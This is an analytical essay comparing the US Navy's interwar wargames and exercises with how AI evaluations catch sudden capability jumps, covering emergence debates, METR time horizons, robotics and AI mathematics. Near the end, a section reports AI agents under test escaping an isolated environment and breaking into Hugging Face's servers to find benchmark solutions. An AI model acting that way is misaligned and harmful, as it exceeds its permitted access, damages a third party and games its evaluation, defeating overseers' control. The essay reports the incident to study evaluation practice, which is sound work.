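Night fighting is a different case, because the games had predicted it. Orange players regularly made risky torpedo attacks in the dark, since the weaker side had to improve its odds before the main battle. The Navy still suffered badly in the night battles in the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943, which Friedman thinks should have surprised it much less than they did.

He mainly blames the lack of night exercises, which the Navy had avoided for safety. Officers could learn from a game that the attack would come, but not how to keep a line of ships together in the dark or tell friend from enemy. The rules were also so complicated that players had far longer to decide than they would have had in battle, as their instructors kept warning them. Radar then encouraged the Navy to think the problem was solved, but it changed night fighting only once ships also had a combat information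 center, where the crew plotted the reports together.

The college had also recommended leaving torpedoes off American cruisers, advice it based on large fleet battles. In 1936 Rear Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the cruisers of the Scouting Force, objected that all other navies kept them. He argued that cruisers might have to fight alone or in small groups long before any great battle, and that torpedoes could then be very useful. The cruiser fights in the Solomons were much closer to what Hart described. This false negative came from giving too much weight to one scenario.

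Another assumption concerned the enemy's weapons. Japan knew it could not match American numbers, so it tried to compensate with individually superior weapons, including an oxygen-driven torpedo. American officers played Japan in the college's games, using its ships and bases, and Friedman finds no sign that the college ever considered such a strategy.

### Searching and fighting in the air

When planners started a Fleet Problem with the two sides close together, they left out most of the search. The games included the search but had trouble representing pilots' navigation errors. Over the sea, pilots had to estimate their position from speed, compass and wind. For flights above 6,000 feet, the 1923 rules allowed for an error of up to ten degrees, enough to put an aircraft about 26 miles off course after 150 miles. Later rules dropped these angles. In 1931 the college introduced a graph that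 gave a 150-mile flight a 25 percent chance of failure, and officers reviewing one game thought even this far too optimistic.

Two wartime battles supported them. At Midway in 1942, land-based patrol aircraft found the Japanese fleet, but American carrier pilots had difficulty finding it even with that information. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, the Japanese found the American carriers before the Americans found theirs.

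The exercises had taught officers that a carrier was probably lost, or at least out of action, once enemy aircraft had found her. By that reasoning, the Japanese should then have won. Instead, controllers on the American ships used radar to direct fighters towards the attackers, and the fighters shot down so many that the air battle became known as the "Turkey Shoot". The Navy had begun experimenting with radar in 1939 and learned in 1940 how the British used it to direct fighters, but neither seems to have influenced the games.

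Nobody had a good way to test air combat. Pilots in an exercise could not shoot each other down, and the game rules calculated the result of a fight from the numbers on each side. The games did allow for a successful defence, since Blue's fighters drove off several attacks in the Siargao game of 1924. But the general belief that the first side to find the other would win depended on fighters having little warning. That belief was reasonable in 1930, but radar later made it out of date.

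The games correctly predicted that both sides would lose enormous numbers of aircraft. The Americans trained many more pilots in response and assumed that Japan would do the same, but Japan trained only a few until 1944. The Navy therefore overrated the Japanese carriers that survived the Battle of the Philippine Sea, which by then had too few skilled pilots to be much of a threat. Nimitz made them Admiral William Halsey's main target for the landings at Leyte Gulf in October 1944. The Japanese used the carriers as bait, and Halsey followed them north while a Japanese surface force attacked the ships off the landing area. The shortage of trained pilots also led Japan to use kamikaze attacks, which Nimitz named as the one thing the games had missed.

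### The battleships of 1939 and 1940

The Navy's building plans seem to be the clearest evidence that it had missed the main lesson. Its programme for 1939 and 1940 still favoured battleships, after more than a decade of exercises with large carriers. In 1938 Congress raised the limit on carrier tonnage from 135,000 to 175,000, enough for two more ships, but the Navy at first ordered only one. On the eve of the Pacific war it had seven fleet carriers to Japan's ten.

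Friedman describes this programme as a reaction against what the games had taught. In 1935 the college's president, Rear Admiral Edward Kalbfus, ranked carriers last among six types of new ship, without mentioning the games. In 1938 the General Board noted that the rapid improvement of land-based aircraft had raised doubts about the value of carriers.

A false positive may help explain why a navy that believed in aircraft ordered so few carriers. The new flying boats of the mid-1930s looked nearly as good on paper as land-based bombers, and no treaty limited their number. If they could bomb Japan's island airfields, the fleet would need fewer carriers. This explanation is Friedman's conjecture, as he found no document containing this argument.

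He also defends the planners, who could not yet count on carrier aircraft to sink a modern battleship at sea. Dive bombers could wreck a carrier, but their bombs could not get through a battleship's armoured deck, although torpedoes were more dangerous. By his count, aircraft sank only two modern battleships at sea before October 1944. A guided bomb that no carrier aircraft could have delivered sank the Italian *Roma*, and he attributes the loss of the British *Prince of Wales* to a lucky hit. Gunfire also sank two modern battleships, *Bismarck* and *Scharnhorst*, as well as the older Japanese *Kirishima*.

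In October 1944, American carrier aircraft, attacking in numbers that nobody before the war would have imagined, finally sank the huge Japanese battleship *Musashi*. Even then, the pilots concentrated on *Musashi* and did no serious damage to the battleships with it, which attacked American escort carriers the next day. Friedman adds that the Navy's carriers were fairly new in the late 1930s, while its battleships were old and needed replacing whatever anyone thought of aircraft.

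This is a good defence of what the planners believed about carriers in 1939, but the count behind it is narrow. It leaves out ships at anchor, and therefore Pearl Harbor, where carrier aircraft disabled the American battle line in a morning. It also attributes the loss of *Bismarck* to gunfire, although a torpedo from a carrier aircraft had first jammed her rudder and kept her from escaping. A battleship ordered in 1939 would not fight until 1942 or later, so the planners needed to judge what aircraft could do by then. According to Friedman's own evidence, the General Board already expected aircraft to overtake battleships at some point.

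Judging carriers by whether they could sink battleships also favored the battle line. *Saratoga*'s raid on Panama had shown in 1929 that a carrier could achieve a fleet's main objective without sinking a battleship. Friedman argues, however, that the Pacific became a carrier war partly by chance, because Japan knocked out the American battleships at the start and held back its own until 1944. He may be right that a different opening would have given battleships more to do, but they would still have had to cross an ocean under air attack, as the games had shown since the 1920s.

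This choice constrained the Navy only briefly. In 1940 Stark persuaded Congress to expand the fleet by 70 percent, and Holwitt notes that this expansion produced the new *Essex*-class carriers.

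## Did the exercises change the Navy, or did something else?

Exercises alone could not supply the trained pilots that the *Essex*-class carriers of 1940 needed, or captains who knew how to use the ships. An umpire could rule that a carrier had wrecked the Panama Canal, but someone still had to pay for more carriers and promote the officers who flew from them. Historians and political scientists disagree about who did this and why.

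### Outsiders and ambitious officers

According to Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, political scientist Barry Posen's book *The Sources of Military Doctrine* finds that military innovation comes from the top down and that civilian leaders largely drive it. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005) give the example of British air defence, where civilian leaders feared failure and intervened while the military resisted.

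Outside pressure seems to have sped up the Navy's adoption of carriers but not started it. Posen's theory would credit the change to Congress and the press, stirred up by Billy Mitchell. The public quarrel over battleships and aircraft did push the Navy to put its ideas into practice at sea by the mid-1920s, as van Tol argues in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997). But in the summer of 1919, before Mitchell's bombing tests, the General Board had already called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet," as Mayer relates in *Incubate Innovation* (2019), and Congress authorised *Langley*'s conversion that year.

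*Winning the Next War* (Rosen, 1994) argues that armies and navies need not prepare for the last war. The MIT notes list American carriers among Rosen's cases and summarise his view that innovation comes slowly, from within a service, as groups compete for prominence. He argues that senior officers with a new idea of how to win create a path to promotion for younger officers who share it. The service changes when those younger officers reach the top, perhaps 20 years later. This would explain why *Saratoga*'s raid in 1929 had so little effect on shipbuilding in the 1930s. It does not explain why the senior officers chose to back carriers, a decision that presumably required evidence.

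### Checks, treaties and tests

Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles stress in a 1994 study, the basis for van Tol's article, that several organisations checked one another. Besides the exchange between Newport and the fleet, the Bureau of Aeronautics supplied the games with data on real aircraft and paid for better ones, and the General Board weighed carriers against the Navy's other needs. The officers involved disagreed about carriers, but van Tol writes that they were all committed to settling such questions by experiment.

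The college corrected the dive-bombing hit rate with figures from the fleet, which is a good example of this process. The magnetic torpedo exploder supports the theory in a different way, because the Bureau of Ordnance's secrecy kept other organisations from finding the exploder's faults.

John Kuehn, a military historian and former naval aviator, emphasises the General Board and the Washington treaty. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), he calls the board "a sort of 'final clearing house'" and says that the Navy advanced partly because of the treaty's limits. Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019) says that part of the board's wisdom was its habit of withholding judgment until after experiments. The board also had access to the top of government. NDU Press's 2018 review of Kuehn's later history of the board mentions a day-long meeting on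 cruiser limits that President Hoover chaired in 1929.

The evidence is mixed on whether a treaty that froze battleship construction left the Navy stronger by 1941. In *Agents of Innovation*, a review of Kuehn's earlier book, Pearlman (2010) thinks Kuehn proves that it did. Van Tol agrees that, without the treaty, a building race with Britain might have used up the money for carriers, but he also thinks the treaty left the Navy too few carriers to experiment with in groups. In *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, a student thesis, Russell (2021) points out that only Britain came close to its tonnage limits before the treaty lapsed. He concludes that the treaty affected the design of fleets more than their size. For example, it classed existing carriers as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age.

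Other historians, including Nofi, give the main credit to the Fleet Problems, though Felker stresses how officers fitted new weapons into their existing idea of a battle for control of the sea. Russell argues that free play let officers experience what a new technology implied and rethink how they would fight. But the idea of the carrier as a striking force was older than the exercises, which could test it and win converts to it. Van Tol traces the idea to Henry Mustin, who ran the Navy's flight school and was describing such attacks between 1915 and 1917.

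Friedman credits the games at Newport for the way carriers handled their aircraft and for the change in the war plan. John Lillard makes a broader claim in *Playing War* (2016), which Horwood and Price quote. He writes that the college "taught decision making and not decisions," and that cheap, repeatable games were central to changing the Navy's tactics, strategy and technology. The career of Raymond Spruance, one of the American commanders at Midway, seems to support both claims, since he had studied and taught at Newport but had never trained as a pilot. But one successful admiral is weak evidence, because nearly all American admirals had attended the college, including those who did badly.

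Trent Hone, a historian and management consultant, combines several of these explanations in his book *Learning War*. In a talk about the book, Hone describes an annual planning cycle that Admiral Robert Coontz set up as Chief of Naval Operations. The cycle linked analysis at Newport, war planning in Washington and exercises at sea, while the General Board looked further ahead. In this view, a Fleet Problem was useful because its results shaped the next year's plans and the next exercise. The Navy also had no single doctrine. Individual commands worked out their own methods, and the exercises showed which worked best.

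His clearest example concerns battle plans rather than carriers. In 1929 William Pratt, then commander of the fleet, introduced a set of prearranged plans so that an admiral could switch from one to another as a battle changed. The fleet tested them in the exercises, and the Navy put them in a manual in 1934.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* (2018) objects that Trent Hone presents gradual improvement as radical transformation. It also says he repeats a story that specialists abandoned long ago, in which gunnery officers obstructed aviation. "Learning" is also hard to test as an explanation, because almost any navy that wins can be said to have learned.

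### From a result to a decision

Rear Admiral William Moffett headed the Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933, and he turned many test results into equipment. The bureau controlled its own funds, so, according to van Tol, work on better engines and arresting gear did not have to compete with other projects every year. Moffett accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in peacetime to find out what the planes could do. He also sent Reeves to *Langley*.

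Moffett was also a skilled politician. According to Mayer, Moffett told Congress in 1928 that aircraft were useful mainly for supporting the traditional fleet, and mentioned carrier raids as a secondary use. Some historians think he was hiding his real ambitions from the battleship admirals. If so, the public record makes the aviators look more cautious than they were, and historians cannot rely on such testimony to tell when someone changed their mind.

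Congress helped by requiring that aviators command all carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations. An officer who learned to fly could now expect to command a large ship. Van Tol dates the law to 1925. Horwood and Price place it among the measures that followed the Morrow Board, a presidential inquiry that rejected Mitchell's single air force in late 1925, which suggests the law passed in 1926. The law fits both Posen's theory and Rosen's, since civilians imposed it and it worked by changing officers' career prospects.

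Pratt linked the tests to decisions more personally. He had led both the college and the raiding force in the Panama exercise before he became Chief of Naval Operations, and he could judge a report from Newport because he had run the games himself. Friedman notes that no other president of the college became Chief of Naval Operations, and dates the peak of Newport's influence to 1930–34.

The link did not last long after he retired in 1933. The bureau that ran the Navy's schools had argued the year before that the college was no different from the others, and in October 1934 the Navy moved it into the school system. The move is puzzling because the new Chief of Naval Operations, William Standley, had just changed the war plan after one of the college's games. Friedman does not know the reason, but he suggests that an expanding fleet may have needed a school more than a laboratory.

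The college's 1935 advice on cruisers shows the difference. Its president, Kalbfus, expected Japan to have 37 cruisers at the end of 1936. At the old treaty ratio of five to three, the United States would need 61. If Japan scrapped its older ships, it would have 28 and the United States would need 47. Kalbfus recommended 57. He based these figures on a ratio that diplomats had agreed for other ships in 1922, and did not work out how many cruisers a campaign would require, as officers would have done in a game.

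Friedman thinks the Navy had already made most of its important decisions by then. This would suggest that an AI testing team's influence depends partly on whom it reports to, however good its tests are.

### Britain and Japan

Comparing the U.S. Navy with the British and Japanese navies makes it possible to test these explanations. Hone and Mandeles (1987) point out in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* that in 1919 all three had to absorb new technology while their budgets shrank. Britain began well ahead, and Admiral Sims told Congress in 1921 that some British naval aircraft were "almost ludicrously superior" to American ones.

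| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of carrier aircraft | Navy | Royal Air Force for most of the period | Navy |
| Careers | Only aviators could command carriers | Naval flying was a poor route to the top | The navy encouraged air training but had no such rule |
| Tests of new ideas | Opposed games and Fleet Problems | Games had little part in planning | Games that, Friedman suspects, rehearsed the navy's own plan |
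| Carrier force when war came | Large air groups and programmes to train more pilots | Small air groups, mainly to support battleships | A powerful striking force with few reserves |

The Royal Navy's experienced aviators moved to the Royal Air Force (RAF) along with its aircraft. Their promotion then depended on a service devoted to bombing an enemy's homeland. Horwood and Price compare the RAF's staff college to a monastery that taught a fixed doctrine. The RAF also opposed larger air groups for carriers, because every naval aircraft meant one fewer bomber.

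The Royal Navy had built carriers before anyone knew what a carrier needed, and it could not afford to replace them. These small ships carried few aircraft, so exercises with them suggested that carriers could do little more than support the battle fleet, which Van Tol describes as "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships." Experience also misled British officers, who had used aircraft in the First World War and thought they already knew what aircraft were for. Friedman adds that the British tactical school gave officers points for aggressiveness even when their decisions turned out badly, whereas Newport taught its students to expect an enemy as competent as themselves.

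The British case weakens several of the explanations. Civilian intervention led to the American law on aviators, but it also created the British air force that held naval aviation back. Outside pressure can therefore speed up a change without pushing it in the right direction. The treaty bound all three navies, so it cannot by itself explain why they diverged.

The American and British navies differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Japan's navy is a useful third case because it controlled its own aircraft, as the American navy did, but had no law on aviators' careers and probably ran less open games. It still had the strongest carrier force in the world in 1941. Strict career rules and free-play games were apparently not necessary for building such a force, but control of the aircraft may have been.

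The games may better explain what happened after the first battles. Friedman argues that the Japanese prepared for a single battle and the Americans for a long campaign, and that this is why only the Americans trained enough replacement pilots. But the United States was also much richer, so it could have recovered from mistakes that would have ruined Japan.

The American navy was not always the better innovator, either. As Thomas Hone, Friedman and colleagues note in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, the British invented the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid. These three inventions made the modern carrier possible after 1945. By then the Royal Navy had its aircraft back, which fits the view that losing them had been the main obstacle.

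### Learning during the war

Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, thinks the war did more to change the Navy than the exercises did. He argues that officers saw what carriers had done in the Fleet Problems but interpreted it through their belief in battleships. As late as 1939, Ernest King warned in his guidance against using carriers for sustained strikes. In the battles around Guadalcanal in 1942, carriers fought alone or in loose pairs, without standard formations or reliable direction of their fighters. After one of these battles, *Enterprise*'s captain wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

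The Pacific Fleet issued common instructions in mid-1943, and by early 1944 several carriers could attack together for days. The exercises had not prepared the Navy for this. Van Tol finds no record that Newport worked on large groups of carriers in the 1930s, and is puzzled that Reeves did not press for it when he commanded the fleet. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the Navy also ended its battleship programme late, only after Midway.

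Trent Hone would reply that the Navy learned quickly during the war because of habits it had formed beforehand. In November 1942 Nimitz ordered every ship to set up a combat information center. He specified what the centers should do but let each ship decide how. Ships tried different arrangements, officers with the best arrangements came to Pearl Harbor to help standardise them, and within a year the centers worked well. This resembles how separate commands had developed their methods between the wars. Jones, however, sees the early reforms of 1942 as the work of a few admirals, with little sign of an organised response. The two accounts are compatible if the exercises had taught officers to experiment but not how to fight with many carriers.

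### If the carrier had failed

Everyone who studies this case knows that the carrier won, which affects how they judge the people involved. In the early 1920s the General Board warned against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons." Kuehn's readers may see this as wise restraint, while critics of the later battleship programme may see it as conservatism. If war had come in 1925, the warning would have looked plainly right, because naval aircraft could not yet carry bombs big enough to sink a battleship. Horwood and Price similarly caution against judging the games of the 1920s by the battles of the 1940s.

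Luck also played a part. Van Tol thinks the five small carriers proposed in 1927 might have left the Navy stuck with the wrong ships, as Britain was. The Navy built only one of them, *Ranger*, but with more money it might have built all five before discovering their faults.

The flight-deck cruiser, which did so well in the games, came from much the same people as the successful carriers. Moffett and Pratt promoted it, and the General Board's building plan of December 1931 began with one. The Depression stopped that plan before Reeves argued against the ship. Moffett's successor, King, tried to revive the idea in 1935. If the Navy had built a class of these ships and they had failed, historians might now blame the failure on the same close ties between Newport, the bureau and Washington that they credit for the carrier.

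Rigid airships, large craft that keep their shape with an internal frame, would be a better test because the Navy did build them. Moffett championed both airships and carriers. *Shenandoah* crashed in 1925, and Moffett died in the crash of *Akron* in 1933. A proper comparison would require following airships through the exercises as closely as historians have followed *Saratoga*. It would need to establish how often airships found the enemy, what the umpires ruled when fighters attacked them, and whether test results or crashes ended the programme.

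The games at Newport had already shown that airships were very vulnerable to fighters. If the exercises showed the same thing and the Navy kept building airships until they crashed, then test results influenced decisions less than the carrier's history suggests. If the exercises instead made airships look good, then free play and a powerful bureau could promote a failure as well as a success, and the carrier's success was partly luck.

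## Have AI evaluations caught sudden jumps in capability?

Carrier aircraft took two decades to overtake the battleship, so the weapons that the Navy's umpires assessed never changed drastically between exercises. AI testers may have only a few months between one model and a much stronger one. To call such a change a jump, they need a measure they trust and an earlier trend that the change breaks. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the measures themselves create the apparent jumps.

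### Jumps that come from the scoring

Jason Wei and colleagues started the dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it, larger ones had it, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply.

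Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced the jump. Under an exact-match rule, a sum with one wrong digit earns nothing. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. More than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and his colleagues also deliberately created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

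Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that abrupt gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that a single mistake could make wrong. Exact matching is also the right rule for some purposes, since an accountant can't use a nearly correct sum. But a tester who wants an early warning would do better to track partial credit, because it starts to rise sooner.

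In a more general objection to both sides, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark may be a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Scores can therefore rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another. If he is right, neither a smooth line under partial credit nor a sharp one proves whether the ability grew smoothly or suddenly.

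Steady progress can look sudden when a job has many steps. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that works through a job with tools, has to get 20 steps in a row right to finish. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

| Success per step | Mistakes per 100 steps | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Task length with an even chance of success |
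|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 12% | 6 or 7 steps |
| 95% | 5 | 36% | 13 or 14 steps |
| 99% | 1 | 82% | 69 steps |

A tester who counted only finished jobs would see the agent go from usually failing to usually succeeding, while one who recorded individual steps would see the success rate per step rise by nine percentage points and could have calculated the effect on the whole job in advance. Real agents do not fit this model exactly, because they can notice and fix mistakes, and a single hard step may stop them every time.

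As the last column shows, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job an agent can finish in half of its attempts. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially and quite predictably, but the success rate on any particular job may still rise sharply within a few months.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known record of this kind is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks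 that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, even when it averages 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

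Nobody has reported a single large jump in this record, but the trend has become much steeper. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, without "any very large jumps". Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. The yearly growth in the table is calculated from the doubling times.

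| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | Faisal |

Forecasters who knew this record well still guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about twelve hours. In early March, Cotra withdrew her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the longest horizon would pass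 100 hours by December.

A rise from five hours to twelve in two and a half months is well above the trend, so this could have been a jump. METR could not tell, because its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new model might have been barely better than the old one or more than ten times better. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

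In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which included much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. That is closer to the faster of the two competing trends. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the old doubling time of seven months would have given about 16 hours a year later, and a doubling time of 3.6 months about 50. *METR Time Horizons*, which had already put the growth at ten times a year, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026.

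So METR's evaluation gave warning, at least to readers who trusted the recent trend more than the long-run average. Two later analyses help show how reliable the evaluation is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

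*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for AI models. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models, so advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Some of the early growth in time horizons may therefore overstate the improvement in capability. The acceleration since August 2025 took place above that range, so this pattern does not explain it.

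METR has also looked for a change of pace inside a company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR also found that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. This too was a warning, but outsiders can check little of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

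### Robots after a flat year

Robot control is a clearer case of a sudden jump in capability. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the relative capability of the best system in the company's index rose 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the following three months. At the earlier pace, it would have risen by about a quarter in three months.

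The index works with odds, which can make a change look dramatic. On precision tasks, the best system's odds of success did not measurably improve for a year, then rose 21-fold in three months. An increase of that size would raise a 1 percent chance of success to 17.5 percent, or a 50 percent chance to 95 percent, so the multiple alone is little guide to what the robot can do. Playground also evaluates models for their developers and may benefit from public excitement about them. But the rise also appears in a simpler measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17 to 25 percent during the year and from 25 to 43 percent in the next three months. Schaeffer and his colleagues' objection is weaker when a jump appears on two scales this different.

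The index could not have been used to predict the jump, because it had been flat and forecasters had no trend to extend, but it did record the jump within three months. The improvement also came from an unexpected source. The top two systems are now general-purpose language models, which rank above every system designed specifically to control robots, so a forecaster who had studied only the specialised systems would have been following the wrong technology.

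### The mathematics of 2026

In mid-2025, the most impressive result in AI mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

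The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model had solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, where a single exception settles the matter. The rest were general proofs from most areas of mathematics, so the model had not simply found one trick that suited a few problems.

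Benchmarks had already shown that AI was improving at mathematics. The Olympiad medal was one sign, and before the October release OpenAI had also announced a success rate of 45 percent, presumably on other problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had even created a suitable test, a benchmark made up entirely of unsolved research problems. Before the wave, it discussed the benchmark with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They also discussed whether there was convincing evidence that AI was speeding up mathematical research at all, and whether it could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

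Mathematicians' reactions suggest that few had expected the size of the change. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was "stunned" to recognise his own technique in the solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. The respondents chose to send in their reactions, and did so two or three days after the news, so these are a rough guide to what the profession had believed. Forecasts recorded before October would be better evidence.

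The benchmarks therefore showed that progress was coming, but not how much or when. This is partly because one false step invalidates a proof, so a model's reliability at each step can improve for a long time before it solves anything new, as in the 20-step example. Scores on a benchmark of open problems stay at zero until the first solution. Such a benchmark can confirm that a model has solved an open problem, but it shows no trend beforehand unless the testers also score partial progress.

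Once the model crossed the threshold, many results followed because each one cost little to produce. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. A human mathematician who suddenly became able to settle such problems might have published a few papers a year, whereas OpenAI could run its model on thousands of problems at once.

The October results also show how average scores can mislead. Complete solutions to 63 percent of 372 problems come to about 234, or 6 percent of those that OpenAI posed. That would be a very low score on most exams, but solving just one of these problems would make a mathematician's career, so the failures hardly matter. A tester who looked only at the average would have dismissed a model that was changing mathematics.

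### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, a capability appeared during an evaluation that did not score it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, had stopped an intrusion into its systems that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

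Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had run them without some of the usual safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the benchmark's solutions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

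The score did not reflect any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that the agents' efforts did not improve the score. Similarly, *Saratoga*'s 1929 raid on the Panama Canal achieved a fleet's objective without adding to its gunnery record, though the planners had at least chosen the canal as a target.

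ExploitGym gave no warning of the break-in, but this is hardly a fault in the benchmark, which was meant to measure success at set tasks. Other tests had given partial warning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had shown models such as GPT-5.6 Sol improving at long, multi-step cyber operations. The company concluded that abilities it had regarded as theoretical also work on real systems. By that account, the ability had grown over time, but the evidence of its use outside a test came suddenly.

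One of OpenAI's teams had also noticed an early sign in late May, when an agent gained internet access that it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about some of the behaviour behind it or understand its significance. OpenAI made repairs and then resumed the evaluations. It now says it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. The useful evidence was in records of what the agents had done, and people could have acted on it without turning it into a score.

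### High scores and unreliable models

Evaluations can also make models look more dependable than they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions, each with three close variants. The team ran 18 models six times on every question.

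The five best models answered correctly on a single try 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, getting 16 out of 16 right. The five averaged 85.8 percent by this stricter standard. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time was 80 percentage points.

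The models' mistakes cluster in certain families of questions. If they were spread evenly, a model that is right on 97 percent of tries would have only a 61 percent chance of giving 16 right answers in a row. The real figure is much higher. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Clustering is better for users than an even spread, since they can learn which tasks to avoid.

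The stricter measure also penalizes a single mistake heavily. Suppose a model gets one question right in five of six tries. Its score on a single try is 83 percent. Any four of those tries include at least one right answer, so its score for being able to answer at all is 100 percent. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four tries exclude the mistake, so one wrong answer lowers its consistency score from 100 percent to 33 percent.

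The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Volunteers who answered the original questions once each, with pen and paper, were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models on the full set. Nobody measured whether the same person would answer four variants correctly four times over.

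Even so, the exam detects unreliability, which ordinary benchmarks are not designed to find. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, as one explosion was enough to show that the Navy's magnetic torpedo exploder could work, but it doesn't show how often the model will fail. The failure rate is crucial for a company that wants to automate thousands of routine decisions, while one success in a thousand tries may be enough for an open problem in mathematics.

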